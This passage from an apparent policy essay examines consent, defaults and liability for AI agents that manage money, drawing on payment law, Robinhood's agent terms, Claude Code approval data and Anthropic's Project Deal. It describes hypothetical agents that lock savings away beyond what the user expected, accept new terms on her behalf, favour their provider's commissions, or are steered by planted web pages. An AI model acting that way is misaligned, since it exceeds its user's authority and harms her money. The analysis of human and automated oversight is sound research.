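The German pension study supports the third step. Bucher-Koenen and colleagues linked pension records to a survey and found that the default had a stronger effect on workers who didn't know whether they were enrolled. This doesn't prove that ignorance kept them in, because a worker who fills in a form to opt out will probably remember doing so. People who don't know their status are therefore mostly people who did nothing and were enrolled by default. But the argument requires only that some people are enrolled without knowing it,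 and the survey makes that very likely.

The first step is easier to dispute. Contract law generally holds people to documents they signed without reading, because nobody could rely on a signature if a private misunderstanding could undo it. On this view, consent is an outward sign, judged by what the other side can reasonably conclude from it.

A provider can conclude very little from inaction, though, because people fail to act by accident far more often than they sign something by accident. If a bank switches on an agent for 1,000 customers and 700 do nothing, some of the 700 probably want the agent, some mean to turn it off later, and some never opened the message. The bank can't tell which customers are in which group.

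Some people on a default may still have consented to it. For example, some of the 700 customers may have read the message and decided to let the agent start.

### What silence has to mean

In *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976), the political philosopher John Simmons explains when silence counts as agreement. He imagines a chairman who tells his board that next week's meeting has moved from Thursday to Tuesday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so everyone has consented. Simmons was arguing against John Locke's claim that people consent to a government by living in its territory. Most residents, like most people on a default, have never been told of a decision and asked whether they object.

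He gives five conditions. Many default arrangements rely on a notice and an easy exit, which meet some of these conditions much better than others.

| Simmons's condition | Do a notice and an easy exit meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| The person is aware of what is happening and that it calls for her consent | Only if she reads the notice and it makes clear that she has a decision to make |
| She has a reasonable period in which to object, and knows how | Only if the notice gives a period and a method, and she reads it |
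| It is clear when that period ends | Often not, because the exit stays open indefinitely |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | Yes |
| Objecting doesn't have extremely bad consequences for her | Usually, unless refusing the agent means losing something she badly needs, such as her bank account |

Making it easy to leave therefore can't make up for a notice that nobody reads. Even people who have heard about an arrangement may not know how to leave it, as happened with some of Roshan's employees.

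Letting users opt out at any time is good for them, but it sets no deadline after which their silence counts as consent. UK workers do have a deadline, because they have one month to opt out of a workplace pension and get their contributions back. An AI agent could set a similar one by watching a saver's account for a month, listing the transfers it would have made, and starting on a stated date, such as 1 March, unless she objects.

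The provider could also check whether inaction reflects consent by asking a random sample of users who did nothing whether the agent is on and what it may do. If 30% can't answer, the provider lacks tacit consent from roughly that share of all users who did nothing.

### Five people who did not say no

A new employee gets a letter explaining that her employer will pay 5% of her salary into a pension from next month, and that she can opt out with a short form. She reads it, thinks it sounds fine and doesn't opt out. She has tacitly consented to what the letter described. If that included a yearly rise of one percentage point in contributions, she has consented to that too. But if the default fund later starts borrowing to buy shares, as Sweden's did, her earlier consent doesn't cover that change.

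Her case is harder if she read the letter, meant to opt out and never got round to it. Her employer can fairly treat her as having agreed, since it gave her a clear and easy way to refuse. But she never intended to authorise the deductions, and present bias makes cases like hers common. It seems reasonable to start deductions on the basis of her silence if she can reverse them, but not to do anything she can't undo.

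A colleague joined in the same week, and her letter went to an old address. Nothing she has done counts as consent, even if the pension is the best thing in her finances. Her employer can still have good reasons for enrolling her, such as a legal duty and the contribution it makes to her pension. It should give those reasons rather than claim that she agreed. If she discovers the deductions two years later and is pleased, she can consent from then on and will have little to complain about, but she won't have agreed to the first two years.

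Suppose a bank updates its app, and the next time a customer logs in, she sees a screen headed "Smart Saver is on", with two lines of text about an agent that will move up to £200 a month into savings. The only large button is marked "Continue". She wants to check her balance before paying for lunch, so she presses it.

She pressed the button deliberately, but only to see her balance. She may also not be free to refuse, if she needs the app to pay for things and the off switch is three menus away. An old clause allowing the bank to "add features" does little to establish consent, because a reasonable customer would take it as permission to redesign the app, not to move her money. *Consumer Agency and Control*, part of a standard for AI financial products from the US consumer group Consumer Reports, would rule out this design. It requires explicit authorisation for a defined scope and time,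 which a company can't infer from general use of a product.

Suppose the invented saver chose "the best return" as her goal, and her agent has locked her £8,000 away for a year at 4.5%, just as her boiler is failing. Someone who delegates a goal accepts that the agent will choose the means, including some that disappoint her. If the agent had picked an easy-access account at 4% and another bank offered 4.2% a week later, she would have been unlucky, but she could not complain that she hadn't consented.

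Locking the money away is different, because it removes access that many people would expect to keep, and the agent could easily have asked. The law on human agents draws a similar line. An agent has authority to do what he reasonably believes the person he works for wants, given what she has told him and what he knows of her situation. The agent clearly went too far if the saver had called the money her emergency fund, but the case is close if she told it nothing. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), an analysis by a UK law firm, counts such cases among the hardest, because the agent stays within a broad permission but produces a result the user didn't reasonably expect.

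An agent can also give consent on its user's behalf. Suppose the saver's bank changes its terms, and her agent ticks the box to accept them so that it can finish a transfer. She never sees the new terms, so whether she has consented depends on what she had let the agent accept. An instruction to handle routine paperwork probably covers a change in how the bank sends statements, just as it would if she had asked her sister to deal with the post. That instruction probably doesn't cover a new rule that she must give 90 days' notice to withdraw her money.

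It is worse if the new terms come from the agent's own provider, because the provider would be proposing a wider permission for itself and its software would be accepting on her behalf. An instruction to "handle the paperwork" should not authorize the agent to do that.

### When the agent or its provider changes

Few users could name the model behind their agent, so they probably haven't consented to a particular one. The saver accepted an agent with a certain aim and certain limits, from a provider that makes its money in a certain way. Her consent should still hold if the model changes but these don't. Switching to a model that interprets her instructions in the same way and makes fewer mistakes is like replacing a fund's manager but keeping its strategy.

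The provider may not know whether a new model will behave like the old one. One failure Ashfords describes is an agent that keeps acting after a model change has altered how it interprets instructions. A provider could check for this by running the new model on the past year's decisions. If the new model would have made the same choice in 39 of 40 cases, and the remaining case involved a one-year lock-in, the provider should tell the saver about the lock-in before the change.

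A change in the provider's business can undermine a user's consent even if the software stays the same. Suppose she chose an agent because its provider took no commission from banks. If the provider starts taking commission, she loses her reason for trusting the agent's rankings, even if none of them has changed yet. She needs to know about the commission and decide again.

Companies often ask for consent to future changes. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* is an example, though it is a pre-release version for employees testing the brokerage's own agent, and customers' terms may differ. Under the agreement, Robinhood can replace Anthropic as the model's supplier, and it promises to notify the testers if it does. A notice counts as received once Robinhood sends or posts it, "whether or not you actually access it".

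Consent in advance can reasonably cover repairs and improvements. But someone who agrees to any future change doesn't know what she is agreeing to, so her consent doesn't meet the condition of understanding. The US rule on replacement pension funds is stricter because it requires both notice and a similar fund. The Consumer Reports standard goes further: a product may not widen its own authority, even if a user's behaviour suggests she would like it to, and open-ended permissions expire after a set period unless she renews them. A user might forget to renew permission to pay her electricity bill, so expiry is better suited to permission to move large sums.

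### Duties that don't depend on reading

Many users will fall between the worker who read her letter and the one who never got it. Daniel Solove, a US privacy scholar, names this middle ground in the title of *Murky Consent* (2024). He argues that most consent to the use of personal data is a fiction. People can't predict what algorithms will do with their data, and asking everyone properly wouldn't work either, because each person would get requests from thousands of companies.

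Solove still wants the law to recognise this weak consent, but to give it much less force. Consent should give a company only limited permission, which regulators could strike down. In return, the company should have a duty to ask for consent appropriately, avoid thwarting people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them, and avoid exposing them to unreasonable risk.

His subject is data, but the approach would suit financial agents well. By pressing "accept", the saver could have authorised her agent to move money between easy-access accounts in her name, where a mistake costs little to reverse. That would not have authorised the agent to lock up her savings or choose accounts based on commission.

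A related view relies mainly on the duty of loyalty. A fiduciary is a person or firm, such as a pension trustee, that must put someone else's interests ahead of its own. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed similar duties for online companies that hold people's data.

Suppose an agent can put the saver's £8,000 in an account that pays 4%, or in one that pays 3.8% and earns the provider a £30 commission. If the law relies on consent, the provider can disclose the commission on page nine of its terms and choose the worse account, which costs her £16 a year. If the provider owes her a duty of loyalty, it must choose the better account whether or not she reads the terms. The duty also protects the worker whose letter went astray, which no form of consent can do.

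There are good objections to imposing a duty of loyalty on companies. Lina Khan and David Pozen argue in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company can't easily be loyal to users if its profits depend on exploiting them, since its managers also owe duties to shareholders. Companies may also ask users to waive the duty, which brings back the problems of consent. The duty also does little to protect users if nobody notices when a company breaks it.

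Loyalty also can't replace permission. The neighbour who moved the saver's money without her permission may have been entirely loyal to her. It would be sensible to use consent to decide whether an agent may act and where its limits are, since the saver can answer a question about a £200 limit. Fiduciary duties would then govern the many choices the agent makes within those limits, because she can't meaningfully consent to each step of a ranking she will never see.

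The public seems to want both a way to opt out and independent audits. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI* reports a 2025 survey that asked 4,073 US adults what would make them trust a financial company's use of AI more. Of these, 53% chose the option to opt out of AI-based decisions and 51% chose independent audits.

Companies have reasons to avoid the stronger duties. In its agreement for staff testers, Robinhood states that its agent is not an investment adviser, a role that carries a fiduciary duty to clients in the US. In the UK, the FCA's Consumer Duty already requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. But Mills warns that a general-purpose AI app can influence people's financial decisions without being a regulated firm, so the companies behind some of the most widely used agents may not owe this duty.

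### When the law treats a payment as authorised

Payment law mostly uses Faden and Beauchamp's weaker sense of consent. Whether a customer has consented depends much more on whether she followed an agreed procedure or handed over her login than on what she understood.

In the UK, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017) treat a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer must consent in the way agreed with their bank. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment, but one of the regulations, *Payer or payee's liability for unauthorised payment transactions* (2023), lets it leave the payer with up to £35 of the loss if someone used a lost or stolen card or login. The bank can't do this if the payer couldn't have detected the theft before the payment, unless the payer acted fraudulently.

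If an agent pays a plumber's £500 bill twice, the user's bank owes her £500 unless the second payment belongs to a series that she consented to. In that case, she has to ask the plumber for the money. It isn't clear whether "pay my household bills" creates such a series, because the agent chooses the payee, the amount and the date. Malcolm Dowden, an AI lawyer at Pinsent Masons, says the core issue is when an agent has exceeded the payer's authority, whether by hallucinating or by pursuing its goal too far.

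In *Modernising payment services regulation*, a July 2026 consultation, the UK government accepts that the payment rules predate AI and asks whether those on consent and liability need updating. The UK's competition authority confirmed in March 2026 that existing consumer law applies to purchases made through AI agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. That helps a user if her agent buys faulty shoes, but not if the shoes are fine and she just didn't want them.

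US law is harder on the user. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that when a consumer gives an agent the login or card details for her bank account, the law presumes that she authorised its payments, even those she did not intend. A credit card payment counts as authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, and apparent authority can arguably cover an agent that exceeds its instructions. By contrast, the law caps her losses to a thief, typically at $50 for a credit card and up to $500 for a debit card if she notifies her bank properly, according to DWT's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025).

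An unwanted $2,000 trip shows how large the difference can be:

| Who booked the trip, and how they paid | What the consumer could lose |
| --- | --- |
| A thief, with her credit card | Typically $50 at most |
| A thief, with her debit card | Up to $500, if she tells the bank in time |
| Her agent, with her debit card details | Probably the full $2,000 |
| Her agent, with her credit card | Possibly the full $2,000, though she can dispute goods or services that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed |

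The presumption about bank accounts ends once the consumer tells her bank that the agent no longer has permission. Turning the agent off in its app may not be enough, because the bank might never hear about it.

Goodwin regards this part of the law as largely settled, and the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, also warns that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes. But Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, expects agents to increase banks' liability, perhaps dramatically. The law is in doubt partly because the rule was written for someone who gives her card or code to another person, not to software. Chargeflow (2026), a company that handles payment disputes, notes that regulators haven't yet applied the test of authority to AI agents. It also reports that, as of November 2026, no law in force in the US, the UK or the EU was written for purchases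 made by agents.

### Robinhood's terms

Where the law is unclear, a company's contract matters more. In May 2026 Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents to a separate trading account and a virtual credit card. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* states that when an agent places orders, "all investment decisions are yours". The agent can read all of a customer's Robinhood accounts but can trade only in the separate one, so customers can limit their losses by putting little money in it.

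For the credit card, a customer either approves each purchase or sets a monthly limit. Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card* makes her solely responsible for transactions that follow from instructions she gives through the agent. She could argue that this wording doesn't cover a purchase that contradicts her instructions. If she set a $300 limit and asked for running shoes, a $280 coffee machine would be within the limit but would hardly follow from her request. However, the same terms describe her as "ultimately responsible" for the agent's purchases, and Robinhood would presumably rely on that. Neither phrase can remove the legal cap on her losses if the purchase counts as unauthorised.

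The card's main contract relies on a default. Under Coastal Community Bank's *Robinhood Gold Visa Cardholder Agreement* (2025), a customer accepts the terms by using the card or by not cancelling within 30 days of receiving it. The 30-day rule meets several of Simmons's conditions, because she applied for the card, has a definite period in which to object, and can refuse without much harm. But the rule is in the agreement, so a customer who hasn't read the agreement doesn't know that her silence counts as acceptance. Using the card is better evidence that she wants it, though not that she has accepted every term.

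The agreement also makes the cardholder pay for purchases by people she has allowed to use the card, even if they go beyond what she permitted. This term was written with family members in mind more than software, but like the US rule on bank accounts, it puts the risk on the person who hands over access.

There are practical reasons for this principle. A bank can't know what a customer told her agent, and customers could otherwise disown any purchase they regretted. These reasons are weaker if the company keeps a record of the customer's instructions. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026) reports that Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instructions with what the agent did. That could resolve some disputes fairly, although Robinhood would be reviewing the evidence in its own disputes with customers.

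Ashfords points out that few users will trust agents if they bear every loss from a technically permitted payment, but useful services may cost too much to offer if providers bear every loss from an unexpected one. It would make sense to divide the losses according to who could have prevented them. A user who removes her spending limit would bear more of the risk, and a provider whose update changed how the agent reads instructions would pay for the resulting mistakes.

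### A permission that a bank can check

Mills concludes that one-off consent may not be enough for an agent that keeps acting. The UK's open banking rules already limit permissions by time and scope and let customers withdraw them, but they assume that a human clicks "approve", so they don't suit an agent that acts days or weeks later. The UK also has no register of agents, so a bank that receives a request can't easily tell a real agent from an impostor.

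The review recommends that the FCA consider leading work on a trusted framework for agents. Each agent would need a mandate recording what it may do, within what limits, and how its user can revoke it. The mandate would be linked to the user's identity, and a bank could check it before acting. The saver's mandate might read: "Move money between accounts in my name, up to £200 at a time and £1,000 a month, with no lock-ins, until 31 December 2027." If her agent tried to open a one-year account, the bank could refuse without guessing what she meant by "best".

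Mills would prefer to build these standards into open finance, a planned extension of open banking to products such as savings and insurance. But open finance may develop more slowly than the agents. The government's consultation also covers a possible new right for payment firms to lodge a mandate with a customer's bank for a series of payments, which could give agents a legal route sooner.

A mandate makes it easier to prove what a user authorised, but it doesn't ensure she understood it. If the provider fills in £500, no monthly limit and no end date, and she presses "accept", the bank will see a valid mandate. The form should therefore leave the most important limits blank, or at least have them expire. Even then, the record proves only what she agreed to at the start, and the bank would still need to know who pays when an agent misreads a valid mandate.

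Until that is clear, Mills expects regulated firms to protect themselves by asking customers to confirm each step. Customers would have to approve the transactions they had hoped to delegate, and someone who approves out of habit may not be consenting much more than someone who does nothing.

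## Approving each action or setting limits in advance

A company that asks a customer to confirm each step relies on her to read the question. Confirmation protects her money only if she sometimes says no, whether or not a habitual click counts as consent. The main alternative is to let the AI agent act freely within limits she sets beforehand, such as £200 per transfer. In Mills's terms, she is an approver under the first default and an observer under the second.

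A hurried user may approve a bad action even if the agent asks her about each one. But if the agent works within limits set in advance, she may never see the bad action, because it fell within a limit she chose months ago or never chose.

Inertia also affects the two defaults differently. Keeping a limit takes no effort, so a bad one can last for years. Each approval prompt takes a little effort, which gives people a reason to turn prompts off. Suppose that turning them off takes a minute, answering one takes five seconds, and the user sees no benefit in them. In the delay model, four prompts a week would be enough for a person with a β of 0.8 to turn them off. A provider therefore can't assume that people will keep an approval default for as long as they keep a pension.

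### Robinhood's two safeguards

In September 2026 Robinhood began offering all of its roughly 29 million customers a trading agent inside its app (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). Customers choose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and give it instructions in plain English, such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock".

The agent trades from a separate account that the customer has to fund. Robinhood turns trade approvals on by default, so the customer reviews each order before the agent places it. Roberts describes approvals as opt-in, but the comparison site Finder agrees with Robinhood that they are on by default. Customers can also limit how much the agent trades at a time. Finder reports that some customers who connect an outside agent don't have approvals yet, so they may have less protection.

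Robinhood's credit card for agents has the opposite default. According to its launch announcement, customers have to opt in if they want to approve each purchase (Robinhood, 2026). Someone who keeps the default approval settings on both products will review a $20 share purchase but not a $200 pair of shoes.

The separate account limits a customer's losses even if she pays no attention, as long as she doesn't borrow to trade. Approvals protect her only if she reads them. She gets a notification after every trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap, but by then the trade has happened. Under Robinhood's terms for staff testers, pausing the agent does not cancel orders the company has already received.

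Those terms also describe approvals as a single switch, and they let testers create automations that run as often as once a minute. One such automation could produce 390 prompts in a trading day of six and a half hours. Anyone who wanted to use it would have to turn approvals off, and the agent could then sell everything in the account without asking. Robinhood lists Loops, a customer feature that runs on a schedule, as coming soon. A Loop that traded once every morning would produce about 21 prompts a month, which a person could still read.

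Even with approvals on, the customer sees only a small part of what the agent does. Roberts reports that in late September agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on Robinhood from a little over 150,000 accounts, or about 200 a day for each account. Most of these can't have been trades, because Finder puts the total value of agents' trading at just over $1.6bn. If they had all been trades, a single month at that rate would put the average trade below $2. The rest were presumably requests for prices and account data. Under "Ask before every action", the customer therefore approves only the actions that the provider thinks worth asking about.

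### What people do with approval prompts

The best data on approval prompts come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, edits files and runs commands on their computers. Until August 2026, it asked for approval before each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks.

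Users may have read the plans more carefully, but there are other possible explanations. Most single commands are harmless, so approving 97% of them could be about right. A plan also gives people more to disagree with, and a programmer may reject a safe one because she prefers another approach.

Users' settings are clearer evidence that they found the prompts a nuisance. By June 2026, about half of active users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of sessions started with prompts turned off.

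Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to find out whether people would catch a dangerous command. The testers worked on coding tasks in a practice environment, and knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

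Programmers working on their own projects would probably do better, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Part of the fall from 17% to 5% could come from differences between testers, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. But five out of six testers missed the dangerous command even near the start, before they had much reason to be tired. Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but they won't necessarily make people good at spotting danger.

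### Anthropic changes the default

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. A program now approves or blocks most actions in place of the user. In the company's test, the program blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps on those plans.

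People who had never chosen a setting got a notice, and their new sessions switched automatically. Those who had chosen a different default might see one question about switching, and those who had fixed their setting kept it. As with Sweden's default pension fund, people who did nothing got a new arrangement, though Anthropic's users received a notice in the product.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the change. It reports that among its business customers, users of automated review submitted about 25% more code changes, and that the new default makes it more practical to leave its models running for hours. An agent that runs longer does more of the work Anthropic charges for. The 25% figure is a poor measure of the setting's effect, because early adopters may already have been the heaviest users.

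The company's evidence from real use has a similar weakness. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. But users chose the type of review themselves, and may have chosen differently for risky work.

The controlled test is much stronger evidence, because the program and the testers judged the same commands, and the gap of 75 percentage points is too large to blame on bored testers alone. A financial company could use similar results to justify removing prompts, but it might have a more direct interest in removing them. A broker that earns more when its customers trade more would profit from every trade made without a prompt. Its automated check might also block fraud very well without assessing whether a trade was a good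 idea.

### Stepping in instead of approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published six months earlier, is more encouraging about people's ability to supervise an agent. It found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions turned off all approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one unbroken stretch of work), compared with 5% for new users.

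Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but now by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action. It therefore advises governments not to require approval of every action, which it thinks would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubled, but 91 of every 100 turns still ran without an interruption.

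New users have less need to interrupt, since they can refuse an action when the prompt appears. People who disliked the agent had also probably stopped using it long before their 750th session. Many interruptions had little to do with danger. People most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32%), and next most often because it was slow or doing too much (17%). The study is good evidence that experienced users steer the agent, but it doesn't show how often they would stop a harmful action.

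An agent can also decide when to ask. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped for clarification more often than people interrupted it. When it stopped, it was offering a choice between approaches 35% of the time and seeking approval only 11% of the time. Because people can't just say "yes" to a choice, such as one between easy access and a higher rate, it is harder to answer without thinking.

### Advisers, coaches and delegates

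People may want to keep approving actions even when doing so earns them less. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested this with 243 people in a bargaining game. Groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player, and nobody knew what the chips were worth to the others. Each person played three games, each with a different kind of AI help from the same model, and could ignore the help on any turn.

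Zhu and colleagues measured each group's gain as a share of the most it could have earned. Groups without AI averaged 54% in an earlier experiment.

| Help available | What the AI did | Players who would choose it again | Change in the group's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser | Suggested a move, which the player could change | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | Commented on the player's own plan | 15% | +2.6 points |
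| Delegate | Made the move, with no veto | 19% | +8.4 points |

The other 21% of players wanted no AI. Groups earned almost nothing extra with the most popular kind of help and gained the most with the delegate. The delegate result is uncertain. If delegates made no difference, a gain that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, or 10% after allowing for the team's three comparisons. The gains from the adviser and the coach were too small to distinguish from zero.

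Zhu and colleagues think players lost money by filtering the AI's suggestions. Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. After hearing from the coach, only 31% changed their planned offer.

This can't be the whole explanation. Accepted AI-assisted offers were almost as valuable with the adviser as with the delegate, and about as numerous. Most of the difference came from offers players made by themselves, which were better in the delegate games. Delegates may have improved bargaining for everyone, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that stronger players may also have chosen to play by hand. In the delegate games, people who never let the AI make an offer earned slightly more on average than those who did. The experiment therefore gives some support for offering delegation to a group, but doesn't show that people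 who delegate earn more than those who don't.

The set-up also favoured the delegate. Players had 60 seconds for each offer, and the AI took more than ten seconds to respond, which left less time to consider its advice. Nobody had told them that the AI bargained better than people did, so it was reasonable to want to check its moves. A saver choosing an account, by contrast, has days to decide and does not have to bargain with anyone.

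### How money differs from code

Anthropic describes programmers as facing dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. An agent that manages savings and bills may take only about 30 actions a month, so its user is much less likely to become as fatigued as someone on her fiftieth prompt. The bargaining game slightly supports this, since each player made only three offers a game and changed the adviser's suggestion far more often than programmers refused a command. An agent that trades every few minutes would be much more like the coding case.

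The stakes in each decision are also higher. People probably look harder at a transfer of £8,000 than at one command among hundreds, but missing a mistake costs them more. Anthropic still recommends that programmers review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It classed only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public platform as irreversible. The share would be far higher for an agent that pays bills, because the user usually has to ask the recipient to return the money.

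Feedback is also slower in finance than in programming, where running the code can show within minutes whether it works. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in finance may take a lot of effort, and doubts that habits from software will carry over easily. Someone monitoring an agent has to notice a problem before they can interrupt, and a bad investment can look fine for years. A transfer may also take only seconds, which leaves no time to interrupt it, whereas an approval prompt appears before the money moves.

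An approval prompt is useful only if the user can judge the proposed action. If an agent proposes moving £500 to another bank at 4.2%, the saver can check the amount and the bank's name, but she can't easily tell whether a better account exists. She also sees only one transfer at a time, whereas a monthly plan would show her the total and the purpose of the transfers. Programmers are willing to reject AI agents' plans, which suggests that she might object to a savings plan too, though nobody has tested this.

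### One month of prompts

Suppose the saver lets her agent pay her bills as well as manage her savings. In one month it takes 31 actions:

- 20 transfers of less than £200 between her own easy-access accounts
- 2 transfers of £500 between the same accounts
- 6 household bills averaging £80, none above £200, to companies she has paid before
- £900 in rent to her usual landlord
- £2,000 into a one-year account at her current bank
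- £190 to a firm she has never paid, for an invoice that turns out to be fake

She would want to stop the last two, since the £2,000 is part of her emergency fund. The provider could set limits by amount, by whether she can undo the action herself, or by whether the payee is new.

| When the agent asks first | Prompts that month | Which of the two bad actions she sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every action | 31 | Both |
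| Anything over £200 | 4 | The one-year account |
| Anything she can't undo herself | 9 | Both |
| Any new payee | 1 | The fake invoice |
| Anything she can't undo that is over £200 or goes to a new payee | 3 | Both |

The limit on amount misses the fake invoice because it is only for £190, and the limit on new payees misses the one-year account because she already uses that bank. Asking her about everything she can't undo catches both, but most of those prompts are for ordinary bills. The combined rule also catches both, with three prompts, one of them for her rent. If she approves the rent in advance, for that landlord and that amount, only two prompts are left.

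With three prompts instead of 31, she could spend two minutes on each instead of 12 seconds and take about the same total time. She might still approve the fake invoice, as most of the testers approved the dangerous command, so some limits should block an action instead of prompting her to approve it. For example, the agent could refuse to lock money away until she changes that setting.

Zhu and colleagues suggest a "veto window", in which the agent announces an action and goes ahead after a delay unless the user objects. Switchcraft gave its energy customers 14 days to object. A veto window would suit the £500 transfers, because the saver can reverse them if she misses the message. A payment to a stranger should instead wait until she approves it.

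The combined rule would still let the agent pay the same £80 bill twenty times without asking. A cap of £600 a month on what it may pay other people without asking her would close most of that gap. Her six bills come to £480, so the cap would add no prompts in an ordinary month.

A provider could require every user's approval for transfers that are hard to undo, since a one-year account locks money away whoever opens it, and let each user choose only the amount above which other transfers need approval. But these limits would not make the agent ask if it kept moving a user's savings to an easy-access account that paid slightly less than the best one, because each transfer would be small, familiar and easy to undo.

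## Whether people notice an agent serving them badly

If an agent keeps a saver's £8,000 at 3.8% when an equivalent account pays 4%, she loses £16 a year and will probably never know. The interest still arrives every month and her balance grows. To spot the loss, she would have to check what other accounts pay, which is the job she gave the agent.

An agent that once served her well can stop doing so in four ways:

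1. Her needs change. For example, she loses her job soon after the agent has locked her savings away at her request.
2. The provider replaces the agent with a weaker one, perhaps by switching to a cheaper model or checking interest rates less often.
3. The provider's own interests start to affect what the agent chooses.
4. Other firms steer the agent with web pages designed to sway it, as a ticked box or a label did in the online grocery tests.

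Strictly, only the provider's interests are sure to create a shortfall. A weaker agent can earn the saver less even when it works entirely for her, and an equally capable agent might be misled by the same web page. She can lose money in all four cases, but different people have the evidence. The provider doesn't know that she has lost her job, and she doesn't know that it has changed the model.

### A market with stronger and weaker agents

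Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the best test so far of whether people notice when a weaker agent represents them. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its staff in San Francisco and gave each $100 to spend. Its model Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. Agents based on those interviews then advertised, haggled and closed deals with one another on the messaging service Slack, without going back to the employees for approval.

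Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The staff didn't know that the models differed. Only one of the all-Opus runs led to real exchanges, and the staff learned which run it was after completing a survey. In that run the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

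In the mixed runs, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost its owner roughly 12% to 13% of the price of a typical deal. In the most striking case, the same seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

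The price differences are less certain than the random assignment suggests, because the agents chose which deals to make. If Opus was also better at finding promising buyers and sellers, the figures overstate its skill at bargaining. Finding better trading partners would still benefit the person it represented.

Staff then rated how fair each deal was on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents scored 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents scored 4.06. People were about 0.2 points more satisfied with their Opus deals on another seven-point scale, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

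A wide range of prices can be fair, though. A broken bike could fairly sell for $38 or for $65, so someone who rates both prices as fair hasn't made a mistake. The participants were also selling things they wanted to get rid of to colleagues, in a market where three of the four runs turned out not to count. They might have examined decisions about their pensions more closely.

Telling the agent to bargain harder didn't help much either. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set. A user with a weak agent may therefore be unable to compensate by changing her instructions.

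### What 17 out of 28 can show

Anthropic also showed people the results of all four runs and asked them to rank the runs by what they had bought and sold. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 ranked the Haiku run higher.

Of the 28 people, 17 (61%) preferred the Opus run. If all of them had been guessing, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. The result is therefore consistent with nobody being able to tell which results were better, but also with a modest ability to tell. If one person in five could recognise the better results and everyone else guessed, about 60% would prefer the Opus run.

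With so few people, the true figure could plausibly be from about 42% to 76%. Anthropic would have needed roughly 200 people to have a good chance of telling 60% apart from guessing. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker models didn't notice their disadvantage. That conclusion fits the ratings of individual deals, but it is stronger than the rankings justify.

Some of the 11 may also have been right to prefer Haiku's results, because the agents bought different things in different runs and getting the right item can matter more than saving $2.45. In the real run, for example, an Opus agent bought one man the exact snowboard he already owned.

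The ranking was much easier than what most users would have to do, because people could compare the results of both agents, while most users would see the results of only one. In the real run, each person took part in between five and six deals on average, too few for anyone to work out the price differences, which Anthropic estimated from 782 deals.

### How many years it takes to see 1%

An investor has the same problem, except that she gets one result a year. Suppose her agent's choices cost her 1% a year compared with a benchmark, such as a cheap fund that tracks the whole market. Her returns will also differ from the benchmark because the agent holds different shares or more bonds, however well it serves her. If those differences typically come to 5% a year (their standard deviation), she can learn almost nothing about the agent from a single year, because a bad agent can easily beat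 the benchmark by 4% and a good one can trail it by 5%.

Averaging over several years reduces the luck, but only in proportion to the square root of the number of years. A common rule is to treat a gap as real once it reaches two standard errors, which means twice the typical error in the average. The time this takes is:

years needed = (2 × typical yearly difference ÷ yearly shortfall)²

With a typical difference of 5% and a shortfall of 1%, it takes (2 × 5 ÷ 1)², or 100 years. If the benchmark matches her investments closely enough that the typical difference is only 1%, it takes four years.

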